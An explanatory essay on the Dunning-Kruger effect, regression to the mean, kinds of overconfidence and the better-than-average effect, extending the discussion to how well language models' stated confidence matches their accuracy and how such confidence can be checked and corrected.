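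Using separate tests removes this distortion but leaves the rest of the regression in place. A reader's comment on *Can the "Dunning-Kruger effect" be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, gives the classic example. Very tall parents tend to have children shorter than themselves, however accurately their heights are measured. In the same way, a perfect test of skill would still show regression, because self-ratings depend on things other than skill.

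### Attempts to correct for regression

In an early critique, *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, Krueger and Mueller (2002) repeated the basic study and argued that regression and the better-than-average effect together explained the result. (Joachim Krueger is not the Justin Kruger of the original paper.) When they removed either one, the errors of top and bottom performers no longer differed in size. They also looked for a variable that linked low skill to overestimation, as the dual-burden account requires, and found none among those they tried.

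Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal with a new analysis of their original data. The pattern shrank when they corrected for unreliable tests, but it did not disappear.

Another criticism was that the pattern depends on how hard the task seems. Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) found that when a task seemed hard, people at every level rated themselves low compared with others. Low performers were then fairly accurate, while high performers badly underestimated their rank. If so, the finding that "the unskilled are unaware" partly reflects which tests researchers chose.

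Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Why the unskilled are unaware*, answered these criticisms with studies of more natural tasks. In one, 124 psychology students estimated their results on a course exam. The bottom quarter scored at the 15th percentile and guessed the 61st, even though the exam was fairly hard and they got only 55% of the marks. In another, 58 college debaters judged how they had done during a tournament where nobody learned the results until after six rounds. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%.

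Ehrlinger and colleagues corrected for luck on the exam by using the students' scores on a second exam five weeks later, which correlated about .5 with the first. This reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of nearly 50 points by only about 5. The correction to the debaters' estimates of the judges' scores was even smaller.

The 5-point reduction is compatible with the example above, in which luck explained half of the gap, because the two calculations concern different people. Ehrlinger and colleagues estimated how a student whose true standing was at the 15th percentile would rate herself. Most students who scored at the 15th percentile had a higher true standing than that. With a correlation of .52 between the exams, their true standing averaged around the 31st percentile. They put their mastery of the material at the 63rd, so they overrated it by about 32 points, compared with 48 if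 we use their score on the single exam.

Thirty-two points is still a lot, so luck on the exam can't explain everything. But the correction deals only with errors in the test. People's self-ratings remain as noisy and optimistic as before, and noise and optimism together are enough to produce the pattern. The same limit applies to *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence* (Feld, Sauermann and de Grip, 2017), which used economics students' earlier grades as a separate measure of skill. Less skilled students still overestimated themselves more, but the relation was significantly weaker than the usual analysis suggests.

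Ehrlinger and colleagues also offered people incentives to be accurate, and poor performers remained overconfident. This is good evidence against the idea that they privately knew how badly they had done and were just saving face.

### Looking for a difference in insight

*The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (Gignac and Zajenkowski, 2020) tested for two patterns that regression to the mean alone would not produce. If less able people know less about their ability, as the dual-burden account holds, their self-ratings should be more scattered than other people's. Self-ratings might also rise less with ability at the low end, which would bend the line relating the two. In a general community sample, Gignac and Zajenkowski found much less support for the dual-burden account than Kruger and Dunning had, and reported that people misjudged their intelligence to the same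 degree at every level.

Hiller (2023) argues in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* that the equal scatter probably resulted from how Gignac and Zajenkowski recoded people's self-ratings. This makes the scatter result less convincing, but it doesn't show that a deficit exists.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, gave versions of the original grammar and logic tests to much larger samples, with about 3,500 people for each test, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They then compared two mathematical models of how people estimate their scores.

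In both models, a person starts with some belief about their ability and adjusts it according to which questions they think they got right. This alone can make low scorers overestimate themselves. Someone with weak evidence about their own performance should rely partly on what they believed beforehand, just as you would if you heard one bad review of a restaurant you liked. The models differ in how often people misjudge whether an answer was right:

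- In the equal-insight model, the error rate is the same for everyone. The best-fitting rates were 40% for grammar and 45% for logic, where 50% would mean pure guessing.
- In the differing-insight model, the rate falls as scores rise. For grammar it went from 45% for someone with no correct answers to 35% for someone with all 20. For logic it went from 50% to 35%.

The differing-insight model fitted better in both studies. With so many participants, the statistical evidence for it was very strong, favouring it by a factor of millions even in the grammar study, where the difference was smaller. But it reduced the total squared error by only 1.0% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. When Jansen and colleagues plotted the results by quarter, as Kruger and Dunning had, they couldn't see a clear difference between the models.

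Low performers are probably somewhat worse at judging their own performance on these tests, but that isn't the main reason the plot looks the way it does.

### Dunning's defence and the item-by-item test

The two sides argued over these results in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cited Jansen and colleagues as confirming the original account and noted that the pattern had survived corrections for unreliable tests. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, replied that regression occurs between any two imperfectly correlated measures, so the pattern's survival shows little about insight. They also noted that the improvement in fit had been small. McIntosh and Della Sala have the better argument on both points.

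Dunning also cited evidence that doesn't depend on the quartile plot. In a class of 95 medical students learning to resuscitate patients, 36 failed the test. Only three of those realised it before watching a video of themselves, and 17 did afterwards. This doesn't establish a special deficit either, because if every student assumed they had passed, only those who failed would be mistaken.

His best example is about compound interest. Asked what £100 becomes after 20 years at 5% interest compounded annually, some people add £5 a year and confidently answer £200. The correct answer is £265. People with no theory are more aware that they don't know. Here the overconfidence has a psychological cause, a wrong rule that feels right, and McIntosh and Della Sala accept that such cases exist. Something similar may have happened with the card puzzles, since solving only 0.3 out of ten suggests that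 people consistently used a wrong method more than that they had bad luck.

Language models could make the same kind of mistake. A model that had learned an outdated version of a programming library might always write the old commands with complete confidence, but hedge about a library it had hardly seen.

Finally, Dunning argued that the misjudgments are real whatever produces them. If students with failing grades expect to pass, the hospital that hires them has a problem regardless of the cause. This is fair but has limited practical use, because anyone who knows that a person scored in the bottom quarter already has the score and doesn't need the self-rating.

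A later experiment, *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022), tested the dual-burden account more directly. In it, 151 students and graduates solved puzzles by choosing which of two options completed a pattern of shapes. The first 48 puzzles measured skill. On a separate set of 90, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4, and at the end they estimated their overall score and rank. Separate sets meant that the same answers weren't used to measure both skill and self-knowledge, and the ratings showed whether people were more confident when they were right.

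McIntosh and colleagues distinguish two measures of insight. Metacognitive sensitivity is how much information a person's confidence ratings carry about whether their answers were right. Metacognitive efficiency compares this with how much information the person had for solving the puzzles. The distinction is needed because someone who is mostly guessing will have low sensitivity even if they make perfect use of what they know.

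Poor performers had lower sensitivity, as the dual-burden account predicts. But their efficiency was no lower than that of good performers, and they were less confident on average. When McIntosh and colleagues modelled what produced the overestimation, they found that it came overwhelmingly from differences in performance and that differences in insight contributed almost nothing.

This is the strongest evidence against the dual-burden account because it measured the supposed cause instead of inferring it from the plot. It covers only one kind of puzzle and only participants who had been to university, and it doesn't rule out cases like compound interest. But it suggests that the account goes wrong because being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones makes a person's self-estimate less informative, not necessarily higher.

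### Could the ablest people be the most overconfident?

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, reach the opposite conclusion from Kruger and Dunning. They argue that overconfidence evolved as a signal of ability, because acting on an inflated self-image harms capable people less than incapable ones. According to a University of Bath statement about the study, the most able people were the most overconfident once the analysis corrected for randomness in both test scores and predictions.

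The researchers first group people by the scores they expected instead of the scores they got. *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, an article for a general audience, explains that this avoids filling the low group with unlucky test-takers. That is correct, but grouping by expectation alone creates the reverse problem, because the group with the highest expectations will contain many people whose guesses were too high.

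The simulated people from the earlier table show how large this effect can be. They have equal insight, a correlation of .29 and a uniform shift of 0.4:

| How the same people are grouped | Low group: self-placement / actual | High group: self-placement / actual |
|---|---|---|
| By performance (bottom and top quarters) | 51 / 12.5 | 71 / 87.5 |
| By self-placement (bottom and top quarters) | 22 / 40 | 94 / 60 |

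The worst performers look the most overconfident when people are grouped by performance. But if the same people are grouped by how they ranked themselves, the most overconfident are those with the highest expectations, who also perform better than average. Both results appear even though ability and insight are unrelated in this set of people, so neither grouping can show whether low performers have less insight into their own ability.

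Dawson and de Meza go further than reversing the sorting and describe treating the randomness in scores and in predictions equally, which is better in principle than ignoring one of them. But an analyst can't tell from two noisy measurements alone how much noise each contains. The analyst has to assume an answer or find it out some other way, and the result can depend on that answer.

In the grammar study by Jansen and colleagues, people's estimates of their scores had a standard deviation of 3.91, and their actual scores had one of 3.40. If both contain the same amount of noise, the estimates still vary more than the scores once that noise is removed. Estimated scores then rise faster than true skill, and the most skilled people are the most overconfident. But if the estimates contain enough additional noise, the least skilled people are the most overconfident.

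A person's single guess at their total score could easily be noisier than a 20-question test. Researchers could measure that noise by asking people for the same estimate on several occasions. Without that measurement, the claim that the most able people are the most overconfident may be true but is not well established.

### The claim about code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports the pattern in six language models that answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Each model rated its confidence in every answer from 0 to 1. The models also compared pairs of questions and picked the one they were more confident about. The researchers turned these choices into a second confidence score with a method that chess federations use to rank players.

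According to the paper, weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones, and models were most overconfident in their worst languages, such as COBOL and Prolog. In Python and JavaScript, their confidence was close to accurate or even too low. The graphs seem to support this, but the statistics meant to measure it do not.

The paper first defines overconfidence, correctly, as confidence minus accuracy. But its main tables use the first confidence score minus the second, which leaves out accuracy. This difference correlates +.775 with performance, so it tends to be larger where the models do better. In one passage, the paper concludes that overestimation is higher for better-performing models and languages, which is the opposite of the finding in its abstract.

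The same table gives identical correlations and p-values for the comparison across languages and the comparison across models. The reported p-value, about .00000002, is too small for a comparison of only six models, where even a perfect rank correlation would have a p-value of about .003. It fits a comparison of 37 languages, so the row for models is probably a copying error.

The second confidence score comes from having a model choose between pairs of questions. These choices show which question the model is more confident about, but not what percentage it expects to get right. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and plotted them beside accuracy. Where the two lines cross depends partly on the rescaling, so the crossing is not evidence that strong models become underconfident.

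Suppose the graphs are right about the first confidence score, and a model reports 80% confidence in every language but gets 45% right in COBOL and 90% in Python. It is then 35 points overconfident in COBOL and 10 points underconfident in Python. Its confidence is useless for comparing languages, but equally so for the languages it is weak and strong in. The graphs therefore give no reason to think that being bad at COBOL *caused* the model to misjudge its COBOL. This may only be the hard-easy effect, which is overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) also finds this effect in models.

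The researchers acknowledge that the effect could be purely statistical and leave the question open. Other papers have added to the confusion over labels. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites work in which models' confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy and calls this an "inverted" Dunning-Kruger pattern, although the original Dunning-Kruger plot also shows self-ratings falling more slowly than performance.

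If skill and self-assessment depend on the same knowledge, more capable models should generally judge themselves better. The evidence is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models predict which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models did better, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. Differences in training could also explain either result.

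### Checks that could find a real deficit

A good test of the code-model claim would begin by splitting the questions for each language into two halves. Accuracy on one half determines which languages count as weak, and the other half supplies the confidence and accuracy for the comparison. This split removes the effect of unlucky questions. Asking more questions also helps, and this is much easier with a model than with a person. If true accuracy is 60%, the standard error of a score is 11 percentage points with 20 questions and about 1 with 2,000.

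If the overconfidence in weak languages disappears on the second half, it was luck. If it remains, the model is too confident in those languages, but the reason is still unclear. The researchers could then simulate a model with no special deficit in its weak languages. It would have the real model's accuracy in each language, the real model's overall average confidence, and an equal ability in every language to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Many runs would show the range of gaps between confidence and accuracy to expect from such a model in the weak languages. Only a gap beyond that range would need another explanation.

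The most informative check compares individual answers. It pairs every right answer in a language with every wrong one and counts how often the model was more confident in the right one. A result of 50% means the model's confidence contains no information about which answers are right. If the figure were 75% for Python and 52% for COBOL, the model would be much less able to spot its own mistakes in COBOL, as the dual-burden account predicts.

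We should expect some decline in sensitivity even without a deficit in self-assessment. A model that guesses more will get more answers right by luck, and its confidence could not distinguish those from its wrong guesses. This is why McIntosh and colleagues measured efficiency as well as sensitivity. A study of models would need a similar adjustment before attributing the decline to poor self-assessment.

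The unadjusted figure still matters most to someone using the model. If it is 75% in both languages but the model is too confident about COBOL, a programmer can lower all of its COBOL confidences and check the least confident answers first. If it is 52% for COBOL, lowering the confidences would correct the average confidence but wouldn't help find the errors. The programmer would have to test all the COBOL answers or use a model that is better at COBOL.

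## Reading a stated probability of being right

When a model gives an answer with a stated confidence of 90%, anyone with a record of its past answers can check how often those given at 90% were right. Whether that rate will hold for future answers depends on why the earlier estimates were off. For decades, psychologists have debated why people's estimates are off, partly because they used the word "overconfidence" for several different errors.

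### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three senses of "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes she got five quiz questions right when she got three. Overplacement is thinking you rank higher among other people than you do. Overprecision is being too sure that a belief is accurate. When people are asked for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the true figure, such as the length of the Nile, they make the ranges too narrow, and the true figure falls inside them less than half the time.

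Overestimation and overprecision can occur separately. A student who is certain she failed an exam she passed has underestimated her score but is overprecise about it. When someone gives the probability that a single answer is right, however, the two errors are the same, because being too sure of the answer means overestimating the chance that it is right. In most studies of language models, researchers ask for this kind of probability. To separate the two errors, they could ask a model to predict its score on a whole test and give a range around the prediction.

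Overestimation and overplacement can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each and paid them for accurate predictions. On the hard quizzes, people got 0.7 questions right on average and thought they had got 1.5, yet they believed they had done worse than other people. On the easy quizzes, they got 8.9 right and thought they had got 8.6, yet they believed they had done better than other people. Moore and Healy argue that people know little about their own score and even less about anyone else's, so their guesses about others stay closer to what they expected beforehand.

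### Why hard questions make people overconfident

The quiz-takers' overestimates on the hard quizzes and underestimates on the easy ones are an example of the hard-easy effect. Noise alone could produce it. Suppose you expect to get 5 out of 10, and after the quiz you have a vague feeling that you got 1. Vague feelings are often wrong, so a sensible guess lies somewhere between the two:

guess = w × (score you expected) + (1 − w) × (score it felt like)

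The less reliable the feeling, the larger w should be. With w = 0.2, your guess is 1.8 on the hard quiz. On an easy quiz that felt like a 9, it is 8.2. You have overestimated one score and underestimated the other without any wish to flatter yourself. (This is regression to the mean again.)

The rival explanation is that people overrate themselves because they like to feel competent. That motive could raise everybody's estimates, but it doesn't explain why people underrate themselves on easy quizzes.

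Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, went further and argued that much of the hard-easy effect in people comes from how researchers measure it. They reviewed 130 sets of results from two-option general knowledge questions, where confidence runs from 50% for a guess to 100%. Someone who knows every answer can only err by stating too little confidence, and someone who is guessing can only err by stating too much, so careless use of the scale is enough to create a hard-easy effect. Bad luck on the test adds to it, as it does to the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

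Juslin and colleagues corrected 17 of their own data sets for these two problems. Before the correction, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for every one-point rise in accuracy. Afterwards, it fell by 0.20 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

They also found that overconfidence depends on how the questions are chosen. People's average confidence was 73% whether researchers had picked the questions by hand or drawn them at random from a defined field, such as the countries of the world. Accuracy was 64% on the hand-picked questions and 72% on the random ones. Quiz writers like surprising facts, which ordinary good reasoning gets wrong. Benchmark designers do something similar when they keep the questions that current models fail, and this probably makes models look more overconfident than they would be on everyday requests.

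### Eleven language models

Moore and three colleagues have since tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models. Overall, their confidence averaged 88%, and 79% of their answers were right.

That nine-point gap depends heavily on the mix of questions. Averaging the six sets equally gives about 80% confidence and 73% accuracy, and the sets differ widely. These are the averages across the 11 models for four of them:

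| Questions | Mean confidence | Mean accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension | 82% | 94% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles from law school admission tests | 84% | 59% | +25 |

Accuracy varies far more than confidence does. The clearest example is the logic puzzles, where four models got about 96% right and the other seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-o3 got 97% right and Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 42%, but both were about 81% confident. Someone who saw only the stated probabilities could not have told which model to trust.

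Science questions and logic puzzles differ in more than difficulty, so Moore and colleagues also built a test in which they could change only the difficulty. They gave a model a person's sex and current age, and asked it to guess the age at which the person would die and to state the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability, so the researchers could compare the model's confidence with an exact figure instead of a count of right answers.

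When a guess had to be within one year to count as right, the models stated a 34.2% chance of being right, but the actual chance was 9.6%. When it could be off by up to 20 years, they stated an 80.5% chance, and the actual chance was 92.0%.

Reasoning models were much better calibrated on this test. Their average confidence was 53.5%, almost equal to their accuracy of 54.2%, while the chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. Moore and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. On their scale, 0 means confidence adjusts fully to difficulty and 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the chat models 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence, which averaged 80%, hardly depended on whether the margin was one year or twenty.

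Some reasoning models had evidently memorised the life tables. An automated check found clear use of specific values from the tables in about 71% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, which still scored a fairly good 0.18 and 0.33. Memory therefore isn't the whole explanation. But both Claude models were badly overconfident about the logic puzzles, so reasoning didn't give them a general sense of their own limits.

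### What a model's overconfidence says about motives

Language models also show the hard-easy effect, apparently without any self-esteem to protect. This partly favours the noise explanation, but it doesn't rule out vanity as a cause in people, since different causes can produce the same pattern.

"Noise" is a slightly misleading word for what some models do. Haiku 3's confidence didn't vary with difficulty, whereas noise would have scattered it randomly around the right value. Both faults produce a hard-easy effect, but they need different fixes. Averaging several ratings removes random scatter, but it doesn't make confidence respond to difficulty.

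Noise also doesn't explain why models' confidence is so high. A model that always gave 50% would also fail to adjust to difficulty, but it would be underconfident on most of these tests. Post-training is probably one reason for the high confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared six openly available models before and after post-training, measuring each model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers. Post-training made the models slightly more accurate but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 percentage points. We should expect roughly this result if the people who rate replies during training prefer confident-sounding ones.

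Models may also have learned overconfidence from human writing. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the chat models' probabilities were multiples of five, and people tend to give similarly round numbers. If people write confidently partly out of vanity, a model could pick up their overconfidence without being vain itself.

### Confidence in an answer labelled as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed models an exam question and one of its four options as the answer, which appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message. The table shows how many points more confident the models were when the answer appeared as their own, for three ways of asking.

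| How the researchers measured confidence | Six open models, average | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the answer is true | +16 | +8 |
| A percentage | +18 | +11 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +27 | +22 |

The effect varied a great deal. When asked for a percentage, Llama 3.1 70B was only 1.5 points more confident in answers labelled as its own, while Qwen3 30B was 35 points more confident.

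A model's choice of an answer is some reason for it to be more confident in that answer, because the choice suggests that it rated the other options less likely. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues attributed all four options to the model in turn, and three of them were wrong. A consistent model's confidences in the four would add up to 100%. The actual totals ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers looked like the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

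This may have affected one of the question sets in the study by Moore and colleagues. In that set, the models rated answers that the researchers had supplied, but the instructions described each answer as the model's own. The models' average confidence was 69%, although only 52% of the answers were right.

As a remedy, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest putting the answer in the user's message and then asking how likely it is to be right. This made the models better calibrated, mostly by lowering their confidence. It is less clear that this helps anyone pick out the wrong answers, because the models' confidence in right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

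### Sorting right answers from wrong ones

A model can have nearly the right average confidence and still be a poor guide to individual questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before each question, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of a set of maths questions and was able to solve 81.8%. Yet only 79.0% of its choices were correct, so it would have done better by attempting every question. Another version, trained by rewarding correct choices, got 87.8% of them right.

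The check suggested earlier for code models measures this sorting ability directly by comparing the model's confidence in pairs of right and wrong answers. Researchers call the result the AUC, for "area under the curve". An AUC of 50% means the model's confidence is useless for sorting, and 100% means the sorting is perfect. Subtracting 20 points from all of a model's probabilities changes its calibration but not its AUC.

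A low AUC may only mean that the test was hard. The efficiency measure described earlier allows for this, and signal-detection theory offers a way to calculate that measure. In a true-or-false test, each statement gives you an impression of how true it is. True statements seem truer on average than false ones, but impressions vary, so some false statements seem truer than some true ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If the impressions are normally distributed and you don't favour either answer, you will get about 69% of the answers right with a d′ of 1 and 84% with a d′ of 2.

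Your confidence can't be more informative than the impressions your answers are based on. Someone who used those impressions perfectly to rate their confidence would have an AUC of 66% with a d′ of 1, and 80% with a d′ of 2. Meta-d′ reverses this calculation. It is the d′ that a perfect self-assessor would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Suppose a model gets 84% of the questions right, so its d′ is 2, but its AUC is only 66%. Its meta-d′ is then 1, and its efficiency, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, is 0.5. A weaker model that gets 69% right with the same AUC has an efficiency of 1, because its d′ and meta-d′ are both 1.

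Efficiency is the right measure for comparing two models' self-knowledge. It suits tests with two options but is hard to apply to an essay or a computer program.

### Predicting success before starting

In most of these studies, the model answers first and then rates its answer. But a user deciding whether to hand over a long job needs the estimate beforehand. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, researchers asked models, before they attempted each of 1,140 short programming tasks, for the probability that they would solve it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at giving higher probabilities to the tasks they solved than to those they failed (an AUC above 50%).

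The researchers then offered each model nine programming jobs, one after another. The model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure, and it could see how its earlier jobs had turned out. The researchers chose jobs so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every job would break even on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 became choosier, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth job, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's AUC didn't improve, so it hadn't got better at telling which jobs it could do. It already had some ability to tell them apart, but this raised its profits only once it started declining the jobs it was less sure of. Its stated confidence remained too high, as did every other model's.

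The models' choices were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated, which is evidence that those probabilities have some connection with what guides the models' decisions.

In a third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software tasks and gave a new estimate after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, even though they were learning what each task involved. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so the estimates no longer separated the two very well late in a task.

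Reasoning models did no better than the others here, although they did on the life-expectancy test. One plausible reason is that anyone can see that one year is a narrower target than twenty, while the difficulty of a software task is less obvious. Extra reasoning may not reveal what the model has failed to notice.

### Inferring confidence from choices

Researchers can't ask an animal how likely it is to be right, so they let it skip trials and check whether it skips the ones it would have got wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea for language models. In its Delegate Game, a model first sees how well a teammate did on a batch of questions. It then answers each new question itself or hands it to the teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible for the team. The model never has to state how confident it is, which makes it harder to succeed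 by imitating how people talk about confidence.

Ackerman had already tested the models on the same questions, so he could check whether they handed over the ones they tended to get wrong. They could do this without self-knowledge, because anyone can guess that a long question full of symbols is hard. He therefore controlled for the effects of topic, length and similar cues on their choices. For some models, he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many educated people would know the answer.

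A weak connection remained. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it was never above about .3. Correctness is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confident and wrong. When Ackerman instead measured confidence by the spread of probabilities over the possible answers, the correlation for the best model was nearly .5. Newer models generally did better.

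Surface cues often influenced the models' choices as much as this internal signal did, and the models sometimes misread those cues. For instance, several handed over factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 played well enough that its team outscored each member playing alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets.

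These results may understate some models' self-knowledge. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate questions, even to a much better teammate, and when a model answers every question itself, its choices reveal little about which answers it is less confident in. The Delegate Game avoids relying on how a model habitually expresses confidence, but its results still depend on how readily the model delegates.

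### Private knowledge of being right

Ackerman's controls only cover the cues he thought of. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) took another approach in *Masked by Consensus*, using three models of similar size. They trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, on a model's internal activity as it read a question, to predict whether it would answer correctly. For comparison, they trained other probes to make the same prediction about that model from a different model's activity.

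On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity usually predicted its success no better than another model's activity did. But the models mostly got the same questions right, about 80% of the time for factual questions and 75% for maths, so one model's likely success was a good guide to another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these, a model's own activity predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activity for factual questions, but no better for maths.

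This is decent evidence that models contain some private information about whether they will recall a fact. The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because one model was right and the other wrong on each of these questions, so any information in the second model's activity about its own success was misleading about the first's. The advantage would be smaller on ordinary questions. Researchers also used a probe to extract this information, and the probe's success doesn't show that the model can use the same information when someone asks how sure it is.

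### Correcting a stated 90%

Suppose a company has kept 100 answers to which a model gave 90% confidence, and 70 of them were right. When the model next gives 90% for a similar question, the company should read it as 70%. Random variation makes that figure uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 78%. If the company had kept only 20 answers and 14 were right, the interval would run from 48% to 85%, which is too wide to be very useful.

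The company can do the same for every other level of confidence, and may find that some levels mean the same thing. If answers at 80% and 90% confidence were both right 70% of the time, the company can ignore the difference between those two levels.

The correction works only if the new questions resemble the old ones. Suppose the 100 answers were really a mixture:

| Type of question | Answers given at 90% | Right | Share right |
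|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Hard | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

The 70% figure is correct for this mixture as a whole, but wrong for each type of question. If the company starts using the model mainly for hard work, so that four out of five of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are on hard questions, those answers will be right 58% of the time. Because of the hard-easy effect, this kind of failure is likely whenever the work gets harder.

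GPT-4o's results in the tests by Moore and colleagues show how large the error can be. On science questions it was 92% confident and 97% right, so a user who had tested it only on those would have added 5 points to its confidence. On the logic puzzles it was 86% confident but right only 36% of the time, and the same correction would have raised the 86% to 91%.

The company should therefore keep a separate record for each type of work, and sort the work by something other than the model's own difficulty rating, such as the length of the task or the number of systems it involves. It should ask for confidence in the same words every time, since the model may give a different figure when it is told the answer is its own. The record can't be used to correct the model's confidence on work harder than anything in it, so someone has to check a sample of the new answers first.

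## Reading a claim to be better than average

You can check a stated probability against a record of the reporter's own answers. A claim to be better than average also depends on how well everyone else does, so it can be wrong even when the person making it judges their own performance correctly. Psychologists have collected such claims since the 1970s, and far more than half of a group usually claim to be above the group's average.

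Driving is the standard example. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) asked 1,203 Americans to rank themselves among the drivers in their state, repeating a 1981 study. On the original answer scale, 93% placed themselves above the median driver for safety and 91% for skill. That scale had no option for exactly average. On a version with that option, 78% rated their skill above average, 15% exactly average and 7% below average.

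### How large the effect is

*The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 124 articles covering 291 samples and more than 950,000 people. Overall, the average self-rating was 0.78 standard deviations above the midpoint of the scale (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84). If self-ratings are normally distributed, about 78% of people rate themselves above average. The last column of the table gives the same conversion for other results.

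| Studies | Effect size | Implied share rating themselves above average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.78 | 78% |
| Personality traits | 0.89 | 81% |
| Abilities | 0.51 | 69% |
| Easy abilities | 1.10 | 86% |
| Hard abilities | −0.52 | 30% |

The figures for easy and hard abilities come from only seven samples in which people rated both. Five samples supplied 95% of all the participants, but pooling the other 286 samples gave the same estimate, 0.78.

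The size of the effect depends on how researchers ask the question. It was 0.91 when people compared themselves with the average person on a single scale (the direct method), and 0.70 when they rated themselves and the average person separately (the indirect method). Asking people what percentage of others they outrank gave 0.62. Asking them to choose between "above" and "below" average gave 1.00, though only seven studies used this method.

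Journals may also have preferred to publish studies that found the effect. When Zell and colleagues tried their most severe assumption about this bias, the effect fell to 0.50 overall but to 0.09 for abilities. The evidence that people overrate their character is therefore stronger than the evidence that they overrate their abilities.

### When most people really are above average

Suppose nine drivers have had no accidents and a tenth has had ten. The mean is one accident, so nine of the ten drivers are safer than average. This can happen when a few extreme cases pull the mean away from the middle of the group.

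Most of a group can be above its mean if the distribution is skewed, but at most half can be above its median. People who estimate their own percentile are in effect comparing themselves with the median, and they still overrate themselves. Skew may explain part of the larger effect found with other methods, but it doesn't explain the whole effect.

Another gap in the driving study is that its participants compared themselves with all the drivers in their state, and volunteers could really be better drivers than the state's average. The 1981 study avoided this problem by having people compare themselves with the other participants, and 88% of the Americans and 77% of the Swedes still claimed to be safer than average.

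Random error in self-ratings, which helps produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern, doesn't explain this effect. Such error raises some ratings and lowers others, so the group's average stays roughly the same.

If 78% of a group claim to be above its median, at least 28% of the group are wrong, but the claims don't show which people those are. A single claim is weak evidence. For example, if self-ratings in such a group correlate .29 with performance, the average that Zell and Krizan found, and both are normally distributed, someone who makes the claim has a 54% chance of being right. Someone who doesn't make it has a 34% chance of being above the median. Admitting to being below the median is therefore more informative than claiming to be above it, because fewer people do it.

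### Competing explanations

One explanation is self-enhancement, the wish to think well of oneself. In an experiment that Zell and colleagues describe, people who had just received negative feedback about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people who had received none. People also seem to claim the traits their culture values. European Americans showed a much larger effect than East Asians on traits such as independence (1.20 against 0.41), but not on traits such as loyalty (0.96 against 1.03). Only three studies made this comparison. Most people probably believe their claims, since they will bet money on outranking others.

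When people rate themselves on a broad quality, they can define it in a way that suits them, which makes their ratings less accurate and can also make them too high. For example, a cautious driver and a fast one can both be above average by their own standards. This is consistent with the better-than-average effect being larger for personality traits than for abilities, which are easier to define and check.

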